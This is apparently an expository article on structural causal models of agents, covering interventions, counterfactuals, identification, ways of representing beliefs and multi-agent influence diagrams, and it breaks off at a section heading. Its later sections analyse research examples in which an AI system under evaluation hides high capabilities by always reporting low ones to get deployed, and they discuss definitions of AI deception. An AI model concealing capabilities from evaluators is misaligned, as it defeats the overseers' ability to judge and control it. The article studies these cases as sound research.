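# Structural causal models of another agent's decision process, and what behaviour can identify

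## What is a structural causal model, and how does an agent fit into one?

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system as a set of variables, each a function of its direct causes and a random term. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system, such as a market or a disease and its treatment. The system can also be another agent, such as a person, animal, firm or computer program that makes choices. Outsiders can observe the agent's choices but not the beliefs and desires that led to them. An SCM of the agent describes how those beliefs and desires might connect what it observes to what it does. How much of this model anyone can recover from behaviour is a separate and harder question.

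The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Econometricians in the 1940s appear to have originated the practice of representing an intervention by altering an equation, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues note in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). Most current work follows computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulation.

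### Variables, functions and the graph

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces structural causal models with the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if someone has connected the gas, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. When someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the equations give well-done meat.

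These equations are structural functions. They also determine a graph, which has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the function for the second. The graph contains less information than the functions. An arrow from the igniter to the flame shows that the igniter affects the flame, but not how, for example whether the function adds or multiplies its inputs.

The grill example has no randomness, but the general definition allows for it. That definition, which Bareinboim and colleagues set out in full, has four parts: random terms, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; one function for each of those variables; and a probability distribution over the random terms. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the random terms. Once their values are fixed, we can calculate every other variable by applying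 the functions in causal order. The distribution over the random terms therefore determines a distribution over the whole system.

In their simplest case, two dice are hidden and an observer learns only the sum and difference of the two numbers. The difference is 0 with probability 1/6, but if the sum is 2, both dice show a one and the difference must be 0. So the sum carries information about the difference, although no arrow joins them. The dice are latent variables, which the observer cannot measure. A belief is also latent, but it is not a random term, because it has causes inside the model.

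### Changing a function

An intervention replaces a variable's structural function and leaves the other functions unchanged. A hard intervention replaces the function with a constant. If someone pours a little kerosene on the grill and lights it with a match, the flame is low regardless of the knob and igniter settings. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the intervention affects only variables that depend on the flame, directly or indirectly. In the dice example, misreporting the sum as 2 is an intervention on the sum, and the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

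A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with another, so the variable can still respond to its causes, but in a different way. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows the new function to take different inputs, which adds or removes arrows. Soft interventions are often the more natural kind for agents. For example, training a doctor to read a scan differently changes how the diagnosis depends on the scan, without forcing a particular diagnosis.

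### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions are observational (what does one variable indicate about another?), interventional (what would happen if someone changed something?), or counterfactual (what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known?). Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented medical population to show that the answers can differ sharply.

A quarter of these people have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant, 95 per cent have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Physicians give a drug to 90 per cent of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the others. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 per cent of the resistant and 30 per cent of the non-resistant survive.

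If a health official forced the drug on everybody, 25 per cent would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40 per cent would. In the records, however, about 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated ones. The drug looks excellent there because the physicians mostly treat people with high blood pressure, who are all resistant and would have done comparatively well anyway.

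The drug would have saved about 2 per cent of the patients who went without it and died. Among those who went without it and survived, roughly nine in ten would have died had they taken it. So the physicians were choosing rather well. Neither the survival figures in the records nor the effect of treating everybody would show this.

Hammond and colleagues list three steps for computing a counterfactual: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction updates the distribution over the random terms using what actually happened. Action applies the intervention to the model. Prediction runs the altered model with the updated random terms. Counterfactuals need the model's functions because abduction depends on which random terms go with which outcomes, and a table of probabilities does not contain that information.

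Observational data rarely settle all questions about interventions, and interventional data rarely settle all counterfactual questions. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models of a treatment and a recovery, both of which produce records that look like two unrelated coin flips. In one model the treatment does nothing. In the other, a quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment, but none of them ever take it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, but no number of records could reveal this. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that either kind of data settles all of the corresponding questions. Data can still settle such questions when combined with assumptions, for example about which arrows are missing, and most of causal inference consists of finding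 assumptions that suffice.

### Where the agent goes

The medical example already includes agents, the physicians. Their decision rule is the equation that takes a patient's symptom and a random term and returns a prescription. It is part of the model, like the equations for blood pressure and survival. Forcing the drug on everyone was a hard intervention on that rule.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) models an agent by starting with an influence diagram, a causal graph with marked nodes for decisions and for utilities, the quantities the agent tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before choosing. Every variable has a structural function except the decision, which has none until the agent picks one. In the paper's example, a recommendation system chooses whether to show a user political posts. The posts influence the user's opinions,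 and the posts and opinions together influence clicks, which the system tries to maximize. Once the system has a policy, which supplies the missing function, the model is an ordinary SCM, and interventions and counterfactuals apply to it as usual.

An agent may not act the same way each time it sees the same thing. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, handle this by making the decision rule a deterministic function of the agent's observations and a random term. Hammond and colleagues write it as a table of probabilities, one row for each thing the agent might observe. For predicting what the agent will do the two forms are interchangeable, although only the function supports counterfactuals. (Both groups also draw the functions themselves as extra "mechanism nodes", which come into their own when experiments change the agent's circumstances.)

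A decision rule in this form maps observations directly to actions. To represent what the agent thinks or wants, a modeller has to add latent variables to the rule. Usually, the observation influences a belief, which combines with preferences to produce the action. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) and *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) both use this chain from observation to belief to action in their models of how people infer each other's mental states. The chain repeats over time as the agent's actions change what it observes next.

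Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, model the inner part as an SCM. Their agents are simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 destinations of six types. A pedestrian's stable preferences produce a desire for one type of place, that desire and the pedestrian's beliefs about which places are open produce a goal, and the goal produces a path. All 24 places are open, but a pedestrian who wrongly believes a favourite one is closed will usually walk to another of the same type. An onlooker who sees only the path could easily mistake this for a difference in taste.

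A belief node does not have to match some part of a brain or a program. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses an SCM to represent an AI system's decision-making in a way that tracks its behaviour, and makes no claim about its actual cognitive architecture. This approach is reasonable, but if two arrangements of belief and preference fit the behaviour equally well, behaviour alone gives no grounds for calling one of them the agent's real state of mind.

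### A bridge that may be closed

A small example, used again in later sections, has all these parts. An agent wants to get across a river, either by a bridge that may be open or closed or by a longer road that is always passable. Before setting out, the agent sees a report S on the bridge, with S = 1 for a good report and S = 0 for a bad one. It forms a belief b(S), its probability that the bridge is open, and then either crosses the bridge or takes the long way. Crossing has utility v if the bridge is open and −c if it is closed. The long way has utility 0.

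In the graph, arrows run from the true state of the bridge to the report, from the report to the belief, and from the belief to the action. The agent's preferences, v and c, also have arrows into the action, as does β (beta), a number that measures how closely the agent's choices follow the expected payoffs. The payoff has arrows from the action, the preferences and the true state of the bridge. No arrow runs directly from the bridge to the belief or the action, because the agent learns about the bridge only through the report.

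An agent with belief b expects to gain v with probability b and to lose c with probability 1 − b. Crossing is therefore worth bv − (1 − b)c, which simplifies to b(v + c) − c. The example assumes that

log-odds of crossing = β[b(S)(v + c) − c],

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of crossing divided by the probability of taking the long way. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and as β grows it becomes nearly certain to take whichever option it expects to pay more. Let v = 3, c = 2 and β = 1, and let the agent believe the bridge open with probability 0.8 after a good report and 0.4 after a bad one.

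| Report | Belief that the bridge is open | Expected payoff of crossing | Log-odds of crossing | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (S = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 | 2 | about 0.88 |
| Bad (S = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

After a bad report the agent is indifferent, so it crosses with probability 0.5. Its beliefs need not be accurate. If the bridge were open after 95 per cent of good reports, the agent would still cross with probability 0.88 after a good report, because its decision uses its belief about the bridge rather than the true frequency.

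Handing the agent a forged good report is a hard intervention on S, and the agent then crosses with probability 0.88, just as it would after a genuine one. Observing a good report and intervening to produce one give the same probability here because the report is connected to the choice only through its effect on the agent. The two probabilities would differ if the agent could also see how high the river was, because high water would make bad reports more common and would also discourage crossing by a separate route. The model also covers interventions that would be hard to carry out, such as setting the belief directly to 0.6, which makes the log-odds 1 and the crossing probability about 0.73.

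### What an observer could learn

In econometrics, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of what an observer could know with unlimited data of the kind available. Two settings of a model are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution over everything the observer can see. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every setting that is consistent with the data and the assumptions. Because the definition already assumes unlimited data, a larger sample cannot make an unidentified quantity identified, and only a new kind of data or a further assumption can.

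The idea grew out of a problem in interpreting behaviour. In 1915, Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright noticed that a supposed demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upward, was really a supply curve. Demand had been shifting, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out the sellers' behaviour.

Some features of a model can be identified even when the whole model cannot. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of the unknowns as identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. A quantity is partially identified when the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible, and researchers usually report it as a pair of bounds. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) uses "sharp" only for the tightest bounds that the model and the data allow.

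In the bridge example, an agent saw a good report and crossed. The probability that it would also have crossed after a bad report depends on how the agent uses its random term. Suppose this term is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent crosses whenever the number is below the crossing probability for the report it sees. Since it crossed after a good report, its number was below 0.88. The chance that the number was also below 0.50, so that the agent would have crossed after a bad report, is about 57 per cent. If the agent instead uses separate, unrelated draws for good and bad reports, the answer is 50 per cent. If it uses one draw but crosses after a bad report when the number is above 0.50, the answer is 43 per cent. All three functions give crossing probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50, so an observer cannot distinguish them by watching the agent or by experimenting with forged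 reports. No function with those probabilities can give an answer outside the range from 43 to 57 per cent, so the bounds are sharp.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) shows the same problem for outcomes with more than two categories, where reordering the categories inside the function can change the counterfactual without changing any interventional probability. A stronger assumption about how agents choose would remove the ambiguity. In a model from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option's total is its score plus a random term, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that if choices arise this way and follow the many-option version of the log-odds formula above, the random terms must follow the Gumbel distribution. At the bridge, Thurstone's assumption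 gives 57 per cent. The assumption may well be sensible, but no record of choices could confirm it against the alternatives that give 50 or 43.

The previous question concerned a single crossing and took the agent's beliefs and preferences as known. An observer at the bridge usually sees only S and the action on each trip. With enough trips, the observer can determine the two crossing probabilities, 0.88 and 0.50. But these depend on five quantities the observer cannot see, b(1), b(0), v, c and β, and other values of the five fit the same two probabilities. From reports and crossings alone, the observer would like to learn what the agent believed after each report, what it stood to gain or lose according to its own preferences, and how closely it follows its expected payoffs. The observer would also like to learn from the same data whether anything like a belief came between the report and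 the choice, as the graph assumes.

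## How can hidden beliefs, including beliefs about other agents, be represented?

In the bridge example, the agent's belief is one number, b(S), its probability that the bridge is open. Researchers also represent a belief as the agent's own causal model, or only as a pattern in how the agent acts. Any of these is enough for a single traveller who reads one report. They differ in which other questions researchers can answer with them, and these differences matter more when agents have beliefs about each other.

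### A belief as a node

The bridge graph has the usual structure, in which belief and desire nodes both point to the action. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) credit models of this kind with much of the progress in understanding how people reason about other minds. These models are attractive partly because the same graph can be used to predict an action from a known belief and desire, or to infer, using Bayes' rule, which beliefs and desires probably produced an observed action.

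A node counts as a belief because of its role in the graph. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) treats a belief as whatever combines with a goal to produce approximately rational action. Its agents see everything correctly, so their beliefs always match the actual state of their surroundings. An observer is unsure of those beliefs only because the observer does not know the initial state. The format also allows false beliefs. The simulated pedestrian who wrongly thinks a favourite place is closed has a belief node with the wrong value.

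A node is useful for answering questions about a particular belief, such as how often the traveller would cross if its belief were 0.6. It is less useful when circumstances change in a way the modeller did not foresee. Suppose the traveller hears that floods have damaged bridges across the region. Its confidence after a good report should fall, but the function b(S) contains only two values, 0.8 and 0.4, which don't determine how far.

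### A belief as a model of the world

A subjective model fills this gap. It is the agent's own causal model, from which the agent works out its beliefs. The table shows two travellers who have the preferences and choice formula of the original example but different subjective models of the bridge.

| | Traveller A | Traveller B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the bridge is open | 60% of the time | 50% of the time |
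| Expects a good report if the bridge is open | 2/3 of the time | 40% of the time |
| Expects a good report if it is closed | 1/4 of the time | 10% of the time |
| Belief after a good report | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief after a bad report | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Belief after a good report, once news of floods has cut the starting probability to 30% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Probability of crossing in that case | 0.66 | 0.76 |

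Before the floods, the two travellers have the same beliefs and cross equally often, so a graph with a single belief node would represent them as the same agent. After the floods they differ, because B puts more weight on a good report than A does. We can therefore use a subjective model to answer questions that we can't answer with a belief node, but an observer has more to find out about it.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) adds two variables to the structural equations to represent the agent's beliefs and how it acts on them. M is the agent's model of the system it belongs to, and D is its decision theory, the rule by which it turns that model into an action. Under evidential decision theory, an agent whose model is m takes the action a with the highest E(U | A = a; m), the utility it would expect on learning that it had done a. Under causal decision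 theory, it takes the action with the highest E(U(a); m), the utility it would expect if something outside the model set its action to a.

Evidential and causal decision theory can lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem. A genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In many versions, smoking is pleasant and harmless. An agent who knows this and follows evidential decision theory will probably abstain, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal decision theorist with the same model will smoke. But a causal decision theorist who wrongly believes that smoking causes cancer will also abstain, so an observer who sees someone abstain cannot tell whether that person follows evidential decision theory or has a mistaken causal model.

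An agent's subjective model may differ from the true one, so it helps to write down both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI weather reporter that answers questions from instrument readings. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual weather, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the reporter's own model, given the readings. A reporter with a poor model can therefore be honest and wrong. If the anemometer, which measures wind, jams and always shows "no wind", a capable reporter that learns of this will disregard the reading and rely on the other instruments, or on how often it is windy. Its subjective model determines this answer even if nobody has ever asked it about the wind while the anemometer was broken.

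To keep the beliefs well defined, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes and that its model has the same variables as the true model. The second assumption is more restrictive. It excludes, for example, a traveller who sorts bridges into lucky and unlucky ones and has no concept of open and closed. This could matter a good deal for AI systems, whose concepts may not match anyone else's.

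*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes how an observer can predict an agent's decisions from the agent's subjective model. The observer writes the agent's problem as an influence diagram, solves it for the best decision rule, and puts that rule into the observer's own model as an ordinary probability table. This method assumes that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs, however wrong they are. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) allows the agent to be wrong about the arrows in the causal graph as well as the probabilities. Its decision maker interprets data through her own causal graph and more often chooses the actions that look better according to that graph. Two people with the same data and tastes may then choose differently because one of them has mistaken an effect for a cause.

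### A belief as a pattern of behaviour

Belief can also be defined by what the agent does, without any hidden variable. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work by Ward and others on deception in structural causal games, which are SCMs with several agents. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.

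The example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second player, the target of any deception, sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack. When the signaller is weak, the target does not attack. It would also not have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target therefore falsely believes that the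 signaller is strong.

This approach lets an experimenter test for a belief by changing what the agent observes and watching whether its behaviour changes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recommends the definition for AI systems because it avoids claims about their minds. The paper also notes that, under this definition, no agent believes both a proposition and its negation, or has a false belief about something it directly observes. However, if the agent would act the same way whether or not the proposition were true, its behaviour cannot show what it believes. For example, a traveller who hates bridges and always takes the long way may have a firm belief about whether a particular bridge is open, but no report about the bridge will change the route and reveal that belief.

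The definition is also coarse. The target in the war game has a 0.9 probability of facing a strong opponent, and it would count as having the same belief at 0.6. Worse, the belief that the definition attributes depends on the stakes. Suppose a traveller maximises expected payoff, thinks a bridge is open with probability 0.75, and gains 3 by crossing it if it is open. If the traveller loses 2 by trying a closed bridge, it sets out for the bridge, as it would if it had seen that the bridge was open. If it loses 12 instead, it takes the long way, as it would if it had seen that the bridge was closed. By the definition, it now believes that the bridge is closed, although it thinks the bridge is three times as likely to be open as closed.

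*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls acting as if certain of something "acceptance", which seems a better word for it than "belief". *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) proposes a broader account, in which a believer is disposed to reason, as well as act, in ways that would make sense if the proposition were true. On that account, a traveller who took the long way but bet a friend at even odds that the bridge was open would not believe it was closed.

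### The "as if" objection

A common objection to all such models is that something can act as if it had beliefs without having any. A thermostat, for example, acts as if it believed the room was cold. Similarly, a traveller would fit the bridge data perfectly if they had only memorised two rules: cross 88 times in 100 after a good report, and 50 times in 100 after a bad one.

The standard reply, on which Bellot and colleagues also rely, is that the model need not describe the agent's machinery. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* takes this line: its agents are "usefully described" as having beliefs insofar as their actions are roughly rational in the light of those beliefs. The reply is stronger than it may sound, because a model with beliefs in it makes predictions that a list of habits does not. Raise the cost of finding the bridge closed from 2 to 4. A traveller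 with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 will now cross with probability 0.83 after a good report and 0.23 after a bad one. The traveller with the two memorised rules will carry on at 0.88 and 0.50. (Someone could of course memorise a longer list, but the list would have to grow with every new circumstance, whereas the beliefs stay the same.)

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) gives conditions under which a person behaves as if they had a causal model. The conditions are axioms about the person's preferences between interventions, such as raising a tax or banning a product. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function such that the person prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. People whose preferences violate the axioms do not behave as if they had such a model.

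The reply limits what it can mean to intervene on a belief. Setting the traveller's belief to 0.6 gave a crossing probability of 0.73. If nothing inside the traveller corresponds to the belief node, there is nothing to set. The figure can then only mean that this traveller would cross 73 per cent of the time if given a report that would move a believer to 0.6. Someone who wants to alter an agent's beliefs directly, by surgery or by editing a neural network, therefore needs to know about the agent's internal machinery.

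### Several agents in one graph

Suppose the report comes from a toll-keeper, who can see the bridge and earns a fee whenever the traveller sets out across it. How informative a good report is depends on the keeper's decision rule. Traveller A, whose belief starts at 0.6, will move to 1 after a good report if A thinks the keeper always tells the truth, but will stay at 0.6 if A thinks the keeper sends good reports whatever the bridge's condition. The keeper's best rule depends on how the keeper expects the traveller to interpret a report.

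A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents several agents in one influence diagram, where each decision node and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is hard-working with probability p and otherwise lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. Getting a job raises the worker's utility by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

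A solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. If p is above one third, this game has at least two equilibria. In one, every worker goes to university and the system hires only graduates. In another, nobody goes and the system hires everyone.

Hammond and colleagues turn MAIDs into causal games by giving every arrow a causal meaning, so that interventions and counterfactuals make sense. Interventions are harder to analyse here than in an ordinary SCM, because the other agents may respond by choosing new decision rules. Suppose someone forces the hiring system to hire everyone. If workers have been going to university and hear of the change in time, they stop going and keep the full payoff of 5. If they don't hear of it in time, they still go and get 4 or 3. If nobody was going to university, the intervention changes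 nothing. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on who knows about it and on which equilibrium the agents were playing. Causal games represent the dependence of one agent's decision rule on another's as an arrow between mechanism nodes, and one can ask, for example, whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every equilibrium.

MAIDs and causal games still assume that everyone knows the graph, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A worker can be unsure what the firm will do, but must know what game the two of them are in. The usual way to relax this assumption comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in the 1960s gave each player a "type" that encodes its private information about payoffs and beliefs. Uncertainty about the game then becomes uncertainty about the other player's type. Both players start from the same distribution over types, the "common prior",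 and each updates it on learning its own type. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the example of a country that threatens to retaliate if attacked. Its adversary is protected against retaliation with probability 3/4, and otherwise unprotected. The adversary knows which, but the country knows only the odds.

### Models that contain other models

A list of types quickly becomes hard to read when the types stand for ways of thinking. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) instead represents each model of the situation as a separate MAID, called a block. A block can contain "Mod" nodes, each of which gives one agent's probabilities for which block another agent is using to make a decision.

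A baseball example shows how one agent's beliefs about another can be represented. Alice, whose team is batting, can tell a runner to steal a base. Bob, whose team is pitching, can order a "pitch-out", a defensive throw that raises the chance of catching a stealing runner from 60 to 80 per cent. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Each manager thinks that the other will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and will otherwise think the decision through. The model has one block in which both managers choose freely, one in which Alice automatically orders a steal, and one in which Bob automatically orders a pitch-out. Alice's Mod node for Bob represents her belief about him by giving probability 0.7 to the block in which he acts automatically and 0.3 to the block in which he chooses freely.

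If Bob pitches out with probability x when he thinks it through, Alice should expect a pitch-out with probability 0.7 + 0.3x. A stealing runner's chance of being caught is therefore between 74 and 80 per cent. To work out x, Alice has to consider what Bob expects her to do, and he is reasoning in the same way about her. The network represents this regress with an arrow from the free-choice block back to itself.

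Gal and Pfeffer show how to convert any such network into a single MAID. The conversion makes a separate copy, for each agent, of every event that depends on the decisions, since the agents may have different expectations about it. The blocks therefore add no expressive power, but they make the model easier to read. Even the baseball example produces a tangled MAID, with nothing to distinguish facts from Bob's opinions. The block format also represents an agent's best response separately from the strategy it actually plays. For example, Alice might work out that she should ignore the experts but still expect to give in to them.

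Someone still has to draw a new network for each situation. Chandra and colleagues see this as a basic limit on using graphs to explain how people understand minds, because a graph has a fixed number of nodes, whereas people can cope with an extra person in the room or an extra "she thinks that he thinks". They propose a small programming language, memo, with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which a few lines of code generate the model for a particular situation. On this view, the theory of mind is the language that generates the graphs.

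### Players who disagree about the game

Under a common prior, two players may have different information, but they cannot start from different views of the situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its basic unit is a subjective MAID, which consists of a MAID and, for each agent in it, a probability distribution over subjective MAIDs. Because this definition is recursive, it captures beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

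The distributions have to satisfy a coherence condition:

P_i(situations in which agent i's beliefs are P_i) = 1.

In words, agents know their own beliefs. An agent may be wrong about the world and about other agents, but it assigns zero probability to situations in which its own beliefs are different.

The running example is an evaluation. An AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. It knows its capability level and reports either "high" or "low" to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing for honesty, but the AI system thinks that the test is for dangerous capabilities and that everyone knows this.

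| | The actual game | The game the AI system thinks it is in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capabilities and the report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if they are high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI system's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |
| An equilibrium | The AI system reports honestly, and the human deploys it if the report is honest | The AI system always reports low capabilities, and the human deploys it if the report is low |

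The equilibrium in the last column holds because highly capable systems are rare. A human who saw only a report of low capabilities, and knew that every system sends one, would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying, which is better than the 0 from refusing. If more than one system in six were highly capable, the expected value of deploying would be negative and the human would refuse.

An outsider who knows all of this should predict that the AI system will act on the game it thinks it is in and always report low capabilities. The human will act on the actual game and deploy the system only after an honest report. Nine times in ten, the system's capabilities are low, so its report happens to be honest and the human deploys it. The other time, a highly capable system hides its capabilities, but the human recognises this and does not deploy it. The AI system's average payoff is therefore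 0.8, rather than the 1 it expected.

The predicted behaviour is not an equilibrium of either game. In the actual game, a highly capable system would do better to report honestly, since the human would then deploy it. In the imagined game, the human cannot check whether a report is honest and would do best to deploy any system that reported low capabilities. An analyst who assumed the behaviour must be an equilibrium of a single game would therefore misread one of the players.

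Two subjective MAIDs, R for the real situation and W for the wrong one, are enough to describe all the beliefs involved. In R, the human is certain of R and the AI system is certain of W. In W, both are certain of W. These beliefs determine the answer to every question of the form "what does the AI system think the human thinks it thinks?"

No common prior could produce these beliefs. Such a prior would have to give R the average of the probabilities that the AI system gives R across the possible situations. The AI system gives R zero probability in both situations, so the prior would have to as well. That would rule out the real situation, which the human is certain of. More generally, Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that the belief systems that fit a common prior have measure zero among all those that agents could have. This result is only weak evidence about real agents,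 because agents who learn from the same world will not end up with beliefs drawn at random. But it does mean that the common prior is a substantive assumption about people or machines, which modellers usually make for convenience.

### Replacing equilibrium with a finite chain of reasoning

One can still define a Nash equilibrium for such games. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that one exists if the game is finite and no agent forgets what it has seen or done, but they argue that it is the wrong solution to look for. The human is certain of the actual game, so from the human's point of view it does not matter what they would do in the imagined one. An equilibrium can therefore have the human deploying at random in the imagined game. But the AI system believes that the imagined game is the real one and that the human knows it, so this equilibrium requires it to expect a sensible person to choose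 at random for no reason.

Their alternative limits the depth of the beliefs and solves the problem from the bottom up. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, so it faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. The analyst solves this problem, puts the answer into the model one level up as a fixed policy, and repeats until the top level is solved. They call the result a recursive best response. Their evaluation uses depth 3 and starts from the assumption that the AI system believes the human expects it to report honestly.

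1. In the imagined game, a human who expected honest reports would deploy the system if the report was low and refuse if it was high.
2. The AI system expects this from the human, so it always reports low capabilities.
3. The real human foresees this, looks at the actual capabilities, and deploys the system only if the report is honest.

This is the same behaviour that the outsider predicted, but now each step has a reason. The weak point is the assumption at the lowest level of reasoning. Suppose the AI system instead thinks that the human expects random reports. The human in the imagined game would then learn nothing from a report, expect 0.4 from deploying after either one, and always deploy. The AI system would gain nothing by hiding its capabilities, so the method would no longer predict that it hides them. The method therefore gives a definite answer in place of a game's many equilibria,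 but that answer may depend on a starting assumption that someone has to choose and a depth of reasoning that someone has to measure. This is probably acceptable for people or programs that really do reason a few steps and stop.

### Whether to consider the other mind at all

All of these models take it for granted that agents think about each other. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, makes that a variable. The model is a causal graph of a conflict between two agents, and its central node records whether one of them reasons about the other's mind. The node is 0 if the agent does not, 1 if it does so but rejects the result, and 2 if it does so and accepts the result. The agent starts to reason about its opponent when

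λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1|

exceeds a threshold. IA is the degree to which the two sides have different information. AT is how readily the agent can work out a best move by analysis alone. RS is the ratio of the agent's own sophistication to the sophistication it perceives in its opponent, so the last term grows when the agent thinks the two are badly matched. The λs are weights. A second threshold, which depends on the strength of the available signals, the agent's sophistication and the complexity of the conflict, determines whether it accepts the result.

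It is useful to ask when an agent should reason about another's mind, since doing so takes effort and is sometimes pointless. Gurney describes different information as a precondition for this reasoning, but the formula adds the terms, so a large enough mismatch in sophistication could trigger it even when both sides know the same things. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying the terms would express the idea more exactly. The answer is still a sketch, because several other functions have no definite form and the simulations have not yet been done.

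In Gurney's graph, a mental activity is a node like any other. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to treating intentions that way. In one of their examples, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and neither affects the other. Yet in the records the heater is on whenever the weather is bad, presumably because somebody is turning it on to keep warm. Adding a node for the person's intention, with an arrow from the temperature to the intention and another from the intention to the heater, would create a loop, because the heater also affects the temperature. Standard SCMs do not allow loops. Giving each variable a time would break the loop but would require data from several moments.

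One proposal, the structural final model, uses two copies of an SCM that share the same random terms. The first copy describes what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and the second describes what did happen. Suppose an agent controls a room's heater. In the second copy, the heater's setting is a function of the temperature *in the first copy*, so the heater is on if the room would have been cold. Setting the heater this way is called an intentional intervention. It lets the model represent the correlation between weather and heater setting without a causal loop between heater and temperature. The agent's goal is whichever effect its choice depends on across the two copies. For example, someone who smokes for pleasure would stop if smoking gave no pleasure, but would not stop if it left no tar in the lungs.

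This represents a purpose elegantly, without adding a node for it. Compagno and Zennaro's case against the alternatives is less convincing for decision-theoretic models such as influence diagrams, which they group with the approaches that create loops. In an influence diagram, the utility is downstream of the decision, and the agent's choice of a decision rule connects the two, so no arrow runs from the utility back to the decision. Structural final models also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and that conditions stay the same while it acts. So far, they can represent goals but not false beliefs about how the world works. For example, they can't represent someone who turns on the heater in July believing that it cools the room. Compagno and Zennaro leave such cases to later work.

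## What does watching alone reveal about the steps between observation and action?

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can learn how often it takes each action after each observation. In the worst case, the observer can't tell from these frequencies whether the agent uses the observation at all.

### Two agents and a coin

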